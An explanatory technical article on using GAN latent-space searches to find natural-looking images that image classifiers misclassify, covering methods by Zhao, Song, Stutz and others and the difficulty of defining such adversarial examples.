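# Searching GAN latent spaces for natural-looking adversarial images

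## What does it mean to search a GAN for images that fool a classifier?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns from a collection of images how to make new ones. One network, the generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image, and changing the numbers changes the image. Since 2017, researchers have used generators to test image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They search for input numbers that produce images that look ordinary to people but that the classifier gets wrong. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) started with a real image and looked for a similar one that the classifier mislabels. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) generated images from scratch instead. More recently,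 *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) ran such a search against classifiers of handwritten digits, of the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection and of the larger ones in ImageNet.

### Small pixel changes

A classifier is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, \dots, k\}$. Its input is an image as a vector, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one, and its output is the number of a class. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, an image has 28 by 28 pixels, so $n$ is 784 and $k$ is 10. Training adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels that people gave to thousands of images. The classifier that a search tries to fool is called the target classifier.

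An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, while the classifier's answer changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe for making one. Take the cost $J$ that training tries to lower, work out for each pixel whether brightening it would raise that cost, and move every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

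$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

They changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, with $\epsilon = .007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of .25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. A better network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They explain that many small changes add up. If the classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$, the alteration shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift can be large when $n$ is in the hundreds or thousands, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

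The limit $\epsilon$ also provides a way to label new images. To say that a classifier is wrong about a new image, we have to know what the image shows, and nobody has labelled it. If it is within a small distance of a labelled image, we can copy that image's label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on such images as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". They argue that this is safe on MNIST even at $\epsilon = .25$, because each pixel is effectively either ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits.

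But the limit excludes almost everything a person would regard as natural variation. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the three norms researchers usually use to measure distance: $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two image vectors, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. None of them matches what people notice. A slight rotation or shift is almost invisible to a person but can produce a large pixel distance, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the pixel distance is small. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) make the same criticism.

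Sliding the stem of a handwritten seven sideways by its own width changes the pixels it leaves from 1 to 0 and the pixels it enters from 0 to 1. The $L_\infty$ distance is therefore 1, the largest possible and four times the generous limit of .25. That limit allows the same seven with grey speckle added, but hardly any of the other ways of writing a seven. Song and colleagues use a stop sign to show why this matters for security. An attacker might put stickers on an existing sign, but might also replace it with a new one in another font or a smaller size, and drivers would still stop.

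Serban and colleagues describe the idea a wider search depends on. Most vectors of 784 numbers are not pictures of anything. Those that are pictures are assumed to lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions, called manifolds. Moving along the surface for one digit gives rotated or shifted versions of it, while crossing to another surface can change the digit. To stay among plausible images, a search needs a map of these surfaces, and a generator provides an approximate one.

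### Generators and latent codes

The generator $G$ receives a vector $z$, the latent code, whose entries come from a random source, commonly a normal distribution. It returns an image $G(z)$. The other network, the discriminator $D$, receives an image and returns an estimate of how likely it is to be a real one from the training collection. The two train against each other. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, state the contest in its usual form:

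$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts $D$ to raise this quantity, by pushing $D$ up on real images and down on generated ones, and adjusts $G$ to lower it. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is $D(x) = P_{\text{data}}(x)/(P_{\text{data}}(x) + P_G(x))$, where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, which doesn't happen in real training, this ratio would be one half everywhere and the discriminator would do no better than chance.

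The code is much shorter than the image. Zhao and colleagues used codes of 64 numbers for MNIST digits and 128 numbers for colour photographs of churches and towers, where each photograph has 12,288 pixel values.

A plain generator offers no control over the class of the image it produces. A conditional generator takes a class label $y$, the intended class, as a second input, and $g(z, y)$ is meant to be an image of that class for any code $z$. Song and colleagues used a conditional GAN called the auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which trains with an extra classifier that predicts the class of each image.

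Now imagine a very small conditional generator for digits, with a code of only two numbers. The first sets the slant and the second the thickness of the pen. Fix the label at 7 and move the code about:

| Code (slant, thickness) | The image | What people see | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | upright, medium pen | 7 | 7 |
| (0.5, 0) | leaning right | 7 | 7 |
| (0.5, −0.6) | leaning right, thin pen | 7 | 1 |
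| (0.5, −1.9) | so thin that the top bar has gone | 1 | 1 |

The first three images are all sevens that a person could have written, though their pixels differ greatly. The goal of a search is to find images like the third. The fourth was also generated with the label 7, but the classifier correctly identifies it as something else. A program that only compares the classifier's answer with the generator's label will wrongly count it as a success.

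Chen and colleagues built something close to this with InfoGAN, a GAN whose training ties chosen entries of the code to visible features. On MNIST, one entry came to control how far a digit leans and another its width. The generator also adjusted details such as the style of the strokes to keep the digits looking natural. When they varied a single entry in an ordinary GAN, the changes had no clear meaning, so a search of an ordinary GAN moves through its latent space without knowing which visible feature each direction controls.

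The problem in the fourth row has also occurred in a real GAN. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) reports that repeated training runs of InfoGAN on MNIST gave inconsistent results, and that changing one of the entries that should control only style sometimes turned one digit into another.

### What counts as an adversarial example once the pixel limit is gone

Song and colleagues wrote down both the old notion and the new one. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, including slightly perturbed ones. Let $o(x)$ be the class that people see in $x$; the usual word for $o$ is an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers that one can consult but not write down as a formula. Let $f$ be the target classifier and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

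$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, some test image $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the classifier and people agree about $x'$, people see the same class in $x$, and the classifier does not assign it. The unrestricted adversarial examples are simply

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

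Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_u$, because any $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ belongs to $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which are the only conditions for being in $\mathcal{A}_u$. But an image in $\mathcal{A}_u$ need not be in $\mathcal{A}_p$. For example, the thin leaning seven is in $\mathcal{A}_u$, but it is in $\mathcal{A}_p$ only if some test image lies within $\epsilon$ of it.

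The definition is broader than its name suggests because it includes every ordinary mistake the classifier makes. One of the MNIST classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked was 98.4% accurate on unaltered digits, so the 1.6% it misclassified were already unrestricted adversarial examples, without any search. A search can produce many new errors, including errors for a chosen class. The condition $x \in \mathcal{O}$ excludes the "fooling images" of earlier work, which are patterns of noise that a classifier confidently assigns to a class although people see nothing in them.

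Whether an image counts as adversarial depends on $o$, which comes from human judgment. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and took the majority vote as the true label. Workers could also mark an image as not legitimate or as belonging to no class.

Later papers have mostly kept this vocabulary. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) describes unrestricted examples as limited by human cognition instead of a norm, and uses the name "natural adversarial example" for work that optimises in latent spaces. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) also distinguishes bounded from unrestricted examples, and notes that later work moved from GANs to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps.

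The phrase does not have one fixed meaning, however. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found the literature imprecise and proposed a stricter definition, for images that an attacker makes by altering an original. The original must have a single correct label, and the classifier must get it right. The alteration must not be one that a pixel norm characterises, although a limit on distance in latent space is allowed. The altered image $x'$ must then meet three conditions:

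- The label that human annotators most often give is the same for $x'$ as for the original $x$.
- The classifier gives $x'$ a different label.
- On average, people rate $x'$ as no more and no less "modified" than $x$, within a tolerance $\Delta$, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 in their own study.

The third condition is relative to the distribution of images the original came from. ImageNet photographs are often old, low-resolution and badly lit, so an altered image with the same defects passes even if it looks little like a good modern photograph. Song and colleagues' definition has no such test. A digit that is plainly computer-made still counts if people find it legitimate and can say which digit it is. *SCOOTER* also excludes images made from scratch because there is no original to compare them with, and it names Song and colleagues' work as the example. Song and colleagues'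 older definition is more useful for GAN searches, since many of these searches have no original image.

### Two places to start, and one missing guarantee

Zhao and colleagues start from an existing image. An additional network, the inverter, finds a code that reproduces the image, and the search tries nearby codes until the classifier's output changes. The intended class is that of the starting image. An advantage of this method is that one can compare the two images directly. For one digit, slightly thickening the bottom stroke and thinning the one above it made the classifier label it a "2".

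They also give a toy example that shows why the nearest point in latent space differs from the nearest point in input space. The data lie along a curve in the plane, and the classifier's boundary is a horizontal line. From a data point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, to a point where no data could occur. A search in latent space moves along the curve instead and crosses the line farther away, at a point that could be real data.

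Song and colleagues choose a class $y$, draw a random code $z^0$, and change it until the target classifier assigns $g(z, y)$ to another class. The intended class is $y$, and they can draw unlimited starting points. Their search is white-box, meaning it uses the classifier's gradients, while Zhao and colleagues' search is black-box and needs only the classifier's outputs. The starting point does not determine which kind of search can be used. Gibson and colleagues, for example, combined a conditional generator with a black-box search of 650 queries for each pair of classes.

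Neither starting point guarantees the true label. Song and colleagues reason that with an ideal generator every $g(z, y)$ would show class $y$, so $o(g(z, y)) = y$, and any code with $f(g(z, y)) \ne y$ would give an unrestricted adversarial example. With a real generator, such a code may not give one. The image may be label-preserving, meaning that people see the intended class and the classifier is wrong. It may be valid, meaning that people recognise some class of the task, but show a different class from the intended one, in which case the classifier may be right. Or people may recognise nothing at all. A program that has only $y$ and the classifier's answer cannot distinguish these cases.

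Starting from a real image helps only as long as the code stays close to its starting point. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small enough changes to the code keep the class, and they observed some cases in which large changes altered it. As they point out, pixel attacks have the same weakness when $\epsilon$ is large, but a pixel limit is easier to check in advance. A change of .007 per pixel is too small to see, whereas moving a fixed distance in latent space may tilt a digit or replace it with another digit, depending on the direction. Song and colleagues therefore had people label the images, while Gibson and colleagues relied on the label given to the generator and their own inspection of the results.

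## How does the search work when it starts from a real image?

Zhao and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, search for an image that a classifier $f$ puts in a different class from a given image $x$ and whose latent code is closest to that of $x$. They first train a generator on a large collection of images like $x$, which need no labels. They then use the same collection to train an inverter, which supplies the latent code where the search begins.

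### Training the generator

Standard GAN training often stalls. Once the discriminator gets very good, it rates almost every generated image as fake, and small changes to the generator barely alter the rating, so the generator gets no useful direction. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) attribute this to how training measures the gap between the distributions of real and generated images. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator is minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the divergence is the same however far apart they are.

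Their example uses two parallel lines. The real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane, and the generator produces the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. For every $\theta$ except 0 the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, so a generator that is off by 0.01 scores exactly as badly as one that is off by 10. Thin surfaces in a space of thousands of pixels rarely coincide either, so real training can run into the same trouble. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance. Think of one distribution as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work, counted as mass times distance carried, that would reshape it into the other:

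$$W(P_{\text{data}}, P_G) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \gamma}\,\|x - y\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the earth. For the two segments this is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves.

Searching over all such plans is not practical for images, but there is an equivalent form that a neural network can approximate:

$$\min_G \max_{C} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{data}}}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))].$$

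The critic $C$ replaces the discriminator and gives each image a score, which can be any number. Training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two images' scores can differ by no more than the distance between the images. Without this constraint, the critic could widen the gap without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which all real data sit at 0 and all generated data at some $t > 0$. The critic $C(x) = -x$ scores them 0 and $-t$, so the gap is $t$, which equals the Wasserstein distance. The critic's slope is the same everywhere, so the generator gets an equally strong gradient however far its data are from the real data.

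Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learn functions that are much too simple. They replaced clipping with a penalty,

$$\lambda\,(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} C(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

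which pushes the critic's slope toward 1 at random points $\hat{x}$ on straight lines between real and generated images. To test it they drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on 32-by-32 ImageNet pictures, once with the penalty and once as an ordinary GAN. They counted a run as successful if its images reached a score of 5 on an automatic measure of image quality. By that standard 147 designs worked only with the penalty, and none worked only as an ordinary GAN.

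Zhao and colleagues used this penalty, and their published image code builds on that of Gulrajani and colleagues. They still had to balance the sizes of the generator, the critic and the inverter to avoid collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that a critic trained to its optimum makes collapse impossible, but a real critic only approximates that optimum, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists collapse among the problems that remain. Collapse is a particular problem for a search that starts from a real image, because no code will reproduce a kind of image the generator never learned to produce, such as a seven with a bar through the stem.

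### The inverter

A GAN turns codes into images and has no built-in way back. Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter $I$ separately, keeping the finished generator fixed, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))].$$

The term on the left is the reconstruction error. The inverter maps a real image to a code, the generator makes an image from that code, and the error measures how far this image is from the original. The term on the right starts with a random code. The generator makes an image from it, the inverter maps that image back to a code, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two codes. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the straight-line distance, and $\lambda$ is 1.

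Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. With reconstruction error alone, the inverter could return any code that reproduces the image, including one far outside the normal distribution from which the generator's training codes came. The search would then look at images around that code, which might be poor. Comparing codes keeps the inverter's outputs close to the normal distribution, but this comparison uses only generated images, and the inverter has to work on real ones.

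For digits, Zhao and colleagues built the inverter by adding two layers, of 4,096 and 1,024 units, on top of the critic's last hidden layer. The inverter therefore reuses features the critic had already learned.

### Searching around the code

Write $z' = I(x)$ for the code of the starting image. Zhao and colleagues define the natural adversarial example as

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - z'\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde{z})) \ne f(x).$$

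It is the image from the nearest code at which the classifier's answer differs from its answer on $x$. Their basic procedure, iterative stochastic search, looks for this code in rings around $z'$:

1. Record the classifier's answer $f(x)$ and set the inner radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$. Add each one to $z'$, generate the image and ask the classifier for its class.
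3. If all 5,000 answers equal $f(x)$, increase $r$ by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
4. If any answer differs, stop. Among the images with a different answer, return the one whose code is closest to $z'$.

The procedure uses only the classifier's answers, so it also works on models without gradients, but it is slow. For the weaker of two digit classifiers, Zhao and colleagues report an average distance of 1.24 between $z'$ and $z^*$. Covering this distance in steps of 0.01 takes about 124 rings, and at 5,000 images per ring, the search makes about 620,000 queries for a single adversarial image. These totals are calculated from the paper's settings. Zhao and colleagues did not report a count, and they measured the 1.24 with a faster procedure. Even as a rough estimate, 620,000 is far more than the 650 queries per pair of classes in Gibson and colleagues' black-box search.

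The faster procedure, hybrid shrinking search, begins with a wide range of distances and narrows it. For example, the program might sample codes at all distances from 0 to 4 and find that the closest one to change the answer lies at 2.6. It then samples from 0 to 2.6 and finds one at 1.9. If it samples from 0 to 1.9 and finds nothing, it samples only the outer half, from 0.95 to 1.9, where the same number of samples lie closer together. Any new success becomes the outer limit, and the inner limit goes back to 0. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the program checks thin rings, working inward from the best code so far, and stops when it finds nothing in a set number of rings in a row.

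Seven halvings narrow a search range of 1.24 to below 0.01, while the basic procedure needs 124 rings to cover the same range. The repeated restarts and the final inward check reduce this gain, and Zhao and colleagues observed a speed-up of about four times, with similar results.

Both procedures give only an upper limit on the smallest distance, because random samples can miss a much closer code. In 64 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction needed, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. Even the best of 5,000 random directions reaches only about 0.43, so if the boundary between two answers were flat in latent space, iterative stochastic search would usually first cross it at roughly twice its true distance. A search that follows the classifier's gradient avoids this problem but needs white-box access. Buzhinsky,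 Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, ran such a search on photographs of faces and scenes and found perceptually smaller changes than those Zhao and colleagues had shown.

### Digits, churches and towers

For digits, Zhao and colleagues trained the GAN on 60,000 MNIST images and attacked two classifiers. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (five in this case), and it was 90.45% accurate on test images. The other was LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, which was 98.71% accurate. They ran the search from 100 test images, ten of each digit. The average distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and fooling LeNet required the larger change on 78% of the images. For comparison, a code of 64 normally distributed numbers typically has a length of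 about 8.

In one example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to make LeNet classify it as a 3. Adversarial images against the random forest tended to look closer to the originals than those against LeNet, which matches the measured distances.

Zhao and colleagues took 126,227 pictures each of churches and towers, reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. To change the classifier's answer from church to tower, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings, or changed a tree into a tower. To change the answer from tower to church in a picture of the Eiffel Tower, it narrowed the tower and turned a woman into a building. They also ran the search on sentences, where it changed the answers of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and exposed cases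 where Google Translate dropped verbs.

A small pilot study used 20 starting images of digits, two of each digit. Each had one adversarial image made to fool a random forest and another made to fool LeNet, and each question received 13 responses. People judged that 88% of the random forest images and 71% of the LeNet images looked handwritten. When asked which of the two was closer to the original, they chose the random forest image 87% of the time.

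Zhao and colleagues also compared their adversarial images for LeNet with images from the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step technique for altering pixels. In 78% of the answers, people found the latent-space changes more natural. This is unsurprising when the alternative is a digit covered in grey speckle, and the size of the preference depends on the strength of the speckle, set by $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other values of $\epsilon$ give substantially different pictures. The 71% for LeNet is more sobering, because nearly three in ten judgments went against the images that fooled the better classifier.

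### Does the picture still show the same class?

The definition of $x^*$ compares the classifier's outputs $f(x^*)$ and $f(x)$, but doesn't include the class that people see. If a classifier agreed with people about every possible image, its output would change only where the digit changed. A search starting from a 7 would move outward until the 7 had become another digit, such as a 1, and would then return this 1 as an adversarial example even though the classifier had made no mistake.

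Zhao and colleagues write that their procedures are "guaranteed to find an adversary", but this would be true even if the classifier had no weakness. A generator trained on all ten digits can produce every digit, so a search that keeps widening will eventually reach an image that the classifier labels differently.

The search also has a problem when the classifier is wrong about the starting image. The church-and-tower classifier got nearly 29% of its test images wrong, and with only two classes, any change from a wrong answer gives the right one. If the search starts from a church that the classifier labels a tower, and the picture remains a church, then $x^*$ is an image that the classifier gets right. Excluding such cases requires knowing the true label of $x$ and discarding the images that the classifier misclassifies, which gives up part of the advantage of working without labels.

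Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, put the missing condition into their definition. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an altered image $\tilde{x}$ counts only if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \ne y,$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. In words, the classifier is wrong, and $y$ is still the most probable label for the altered image. Nobody can compute $p$ for handwriting, so in practice they trained a separate generative model for each class. A model that has seen only sevens should produce only sevens, wherever the code moves. They also limited how far the code could move. This needs labelled training images, which Zhao and colleagues' method does not, and it works only as well as the models do. Some of the letters that Stutz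 and colleagues generated were irregular enough that they did not count them as true members of the class.

Stutz and colleagues found such examples "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary pixel-based ones. Buzhinsky and colleagues, who also trained one generator per digit, had similar difficulty on MNIST, where their search had to move so far that it left the region of codes on which the generators had trained. Converted to the units that Zhao and colleagues used, their average distances were between about 2.4 and 2.7, for classifiers with accuracies between 98.2% and 99.2%. Zhao and colleagues' average for LeNet was only 1.61, even though their random sampling should overstate distances more than a gradient search does. One explanation is that in a latent space shared by all ten digits, some of the short moves that change the classifier's answer also turn the image into a different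 digit. The comparison is only suggestive, since the generators, classifiers and exact starting codes also differed.

Zhao and colleagues' pilot study cannot show how often this happened. The researchers asked people whether the images looked handwritten and which was closer to the original, but not which digit they saw. People could sensibly answer both questions about a perfectly written 3 that began as a 5. The study also left out the photographs, where the doubt is greater. If a tree in a picture of a church has become a tower, the picture now shows a tower, and a classifier that changes its answer may be doing what its users would want. Even the original labels may be open to argument, since many churches have towers.

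Zhao and colleagues reply that large pixel changes have the same problem, and they point to an 8 among their own fast-gradient images that might pass for another digit. The reply is fair as a comparison between methods, but iterative stochastic search has no limit set in advance. It widens until the classifier's answer changes, so it searches farthest against the classifiers that are hardest to fool, and in those cases the digit is most likely to have changed too. Zhao and colleagues recognize this, but they argue that if the image has to become a different digit before the classifier changes its answer, the large distance correctly marks a good classifier. This argument supports using distance to compare classifiers, but it does not make the image itself an adversarial example.

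### When the inverter misses

The search starts from $z'$, and the image at $z'$ is $G(z')$, not $x$. The total change from the original to the adversarial image therefore has two parts:

$$x^* - x = \underbrace{G(z^*) - G(z')}_{\text{made by the search}} + \underbrace{G(z') - x}_{\text{made by the inverter}}.$$

Suppose the original image is a 4 whose top is almost closed. If the inverter returns the code of a 4 with the top fully closed, the classifier may already label $G(z')$ a 9. Codes right next to $z'$ will then usually give a 9 as well, so the search succeeds in its first ring and reports a distance below 0.01. This makes the classifier look extremely fragile, even though most of the change came from the inverter. If the inverter instead returns a cleaner, more typical 4 than the original, the search starts farther from the boundary and overstates how much change the original would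 have needed.

A simple way to check whether reconstruction itself causes errors is to run the classifier on the reconstructions before any search begins. On MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues' five classifiers were between 98.6% and 99.1% accurate on reconstructed digits, about the same as on the originals, so reconstruction caused few errors. But they found each digit's code by gradient descent with four restarts, rather than with an inverter network. Zhao and colleagues give distances but no such accuracy figure for their inverter.

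Zhao and colleagues say that the inverter's accuracy matters for "searching adversaries in the right neighborhood", and that adjusting the code it returns, with the GAN held fixed, improved their results. Researchers who edit photographs with GANs call this hybrid inversion. *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes it as using a trained network to guess the code, then an optimiser to adjust the guess so that the generated image is closer to the photograph. The network needs only a single pass but is generally less accurate than optimisation, according to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022). Starting the optimiser from the network's guess is faster than starting from nothing. The optimiser needs gradients only from the generator, so the target classifier can remain a black box.

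Optimisation can settle on an odd code that reproduces the picture but whose neighbouring codes produce poor images, a problem that the inverter's training was meant to prevent. One remedy the survey describes is to also require that the inverter map the generated image back to roughly the same code. Adjusting the code does not help if the generator cannot produce the picture at all.

### Distance as a measure of robustness

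Zhao and colleagues also proposed using the search to rank classifiers without labelled test images. If better classifiers need larger changes, they could be ranked by the average distance between $z'$ and $z^*$. The team tested this on digits, using networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 units, and the distance rose with accuracy. They then trained 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, measures against overfitting and amount of training data, and again found a strong correlation between accuracy and distance.

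Later work ties the quantity they call robustness more closely to ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked them through latent codes. With more training data, both the error on normal test images and the success rate of the latent attack fell, while the success rates of pixel attacks hardly changed. Their explanation is that the latent attack deliberately searches for ordinary errors, meaning images that could have come from the real data but that the classifier gets wrong.

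Buzhinsky and colleagues compared robustness to pixel changes with robustness to latent changes. They trained one face classifier normally and another on images with visible noise added, which is known to protect against pixel attacks. Fooling the noise-trained classifier took pixel changes about three and a half times as large. The average latent distances were almost the same, 0.0957 for the noise-trained classifier and 0.0972 for the normal one, in units scaled for the length of the code. With bedrooms and churches, the noise-trained classifier withstood pixel changes more than five times as large, but its latent distance was slightly smaller. So on photographs, a large latent distance doesn't indicate that a classifier will withstand small pixel changes.

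The measure seems coarse even as a stand-in for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' digit classifiers included a network with only two hidden units, which is easy to tell apart from a good one. Buzhinsky and colleagues' five MNIST classifiers were all at least 98% accurate, and the measure did not rank them by accuracy. At the lower of the two noise settings they tried, a classifier with 98.3% accuracy, the second lowest of the five, had the largest average distance from real images, while the most accurate, at 99.2%, had the second smallest. The differences were small, and they came from 600 images and a search that does not always find the nearest code. But someone choosing between two good classifiers would face differences of about that size.

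## How can the search make an adversarial image without a starting image?

Song and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018) start the search from a random latent code and follow the target classifier's gradient, so their method needs neither an inverter nor a suitable real image. Researchers still start from real images too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, encodes a real picture with the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and then adjusts the code.

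There is no original image to take a label from, so the intended class is simply the label given to the generator. The generator must therefore reliably produce sevens when given the label 7, which is why Song and colleagues chose an AC-GAN.

### Training the AC-GAN

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, introduced the design. Their discriminator gives two outputs for each image: a probability that the image is real, and a probability for each class. Training uses one quantity for each output:

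$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_{\text{fake}})],$$

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid x_{\text{fake}})].$$

Training the discriminator raises $L_S + L_C$, and training the generator raises $L_C - L_S$. The two networks have opposing objectives for realism, but both objectives increase when the class of a generated image is easier to recognise.

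Song and colleagues replaced the real-or-fake probability with the Wasserstein critic and gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues. Write $C(x)$ for the critic's score and $a(y \mid x)$ for the auxiliary classifier's confidence that $x$ shows class $y$. The generator's training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\,C(g(z,y)) + \log a(y \mid g(z,y))\,\big].$$

The first term trains the generator to raise the critic's score for its images, and the second trains it to raise the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the requested label. If the generator receives the label 7 and draws a realistic 1, the critic may score it highly, but a confidence of 0.02 in "7" adds 3.9 to the loss. A clear 7 with a confidence of 0.98 adds only 0.02. The logarithm has the opposite sign in Song and colleagues' printed formula, which would train the generator to avoid the requested class. This is evidently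 a sign error, as Odena and colleagues' $L_C - L_S$ confirms.

The critic and the auxiliary classifier train together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}[C(g(z,y))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log a(y \mid x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} C(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big].$$

The first two terms widen the gap between the critic's scores for real and generated images. The third trains the auxiliary classifier to label real images, and the last is the gradient penalty. Odena and colleagues also trained the classifier on generated images, with the requested label as the correct answer, but this formula leaves that part out.

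Song and colleagues trained a separate AC-GAN for each of three image collections: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), and CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which they divided into female and male). For the two digit collections, they adapted a network by Gulrajani and colleagues whose latent code has 128 numbers. They trained the AC-GANs on all the available images, including the test images and, for SVHN, another 531,131 pictures. The target classifiers were trained only on the training images. Song and colleagues justify this difference by assuming that an attacker can collect many images. The generator could therefore also learn ways of writing a digit that were missing from the classifier's training images.

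### The attack loss

Once training ends, the generator, the auxiliary classifier and the target classifier all stay fixed. The search changes only the code. In a targeted attack, one chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should see, and a target class $y_t$, which the classifier should report. Write $f(y \mid x)$ for the target classifier's confidence in class $y$. The search lowers a total loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the weighted sum

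$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

For a code of $d$ numbers and a random start $z^0$, the three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log a(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is a hinge penalty on how far each coordinate moves. It is zero up to a distance of $\epsilon$ and grows in proportion to any distance beyond that.

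Song and colleagues use the hinge to keep the images varied. Without it, they warn, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The hinge should also help keep the images typical, because it holds the search close to the random start, which is a typical code for the generator.

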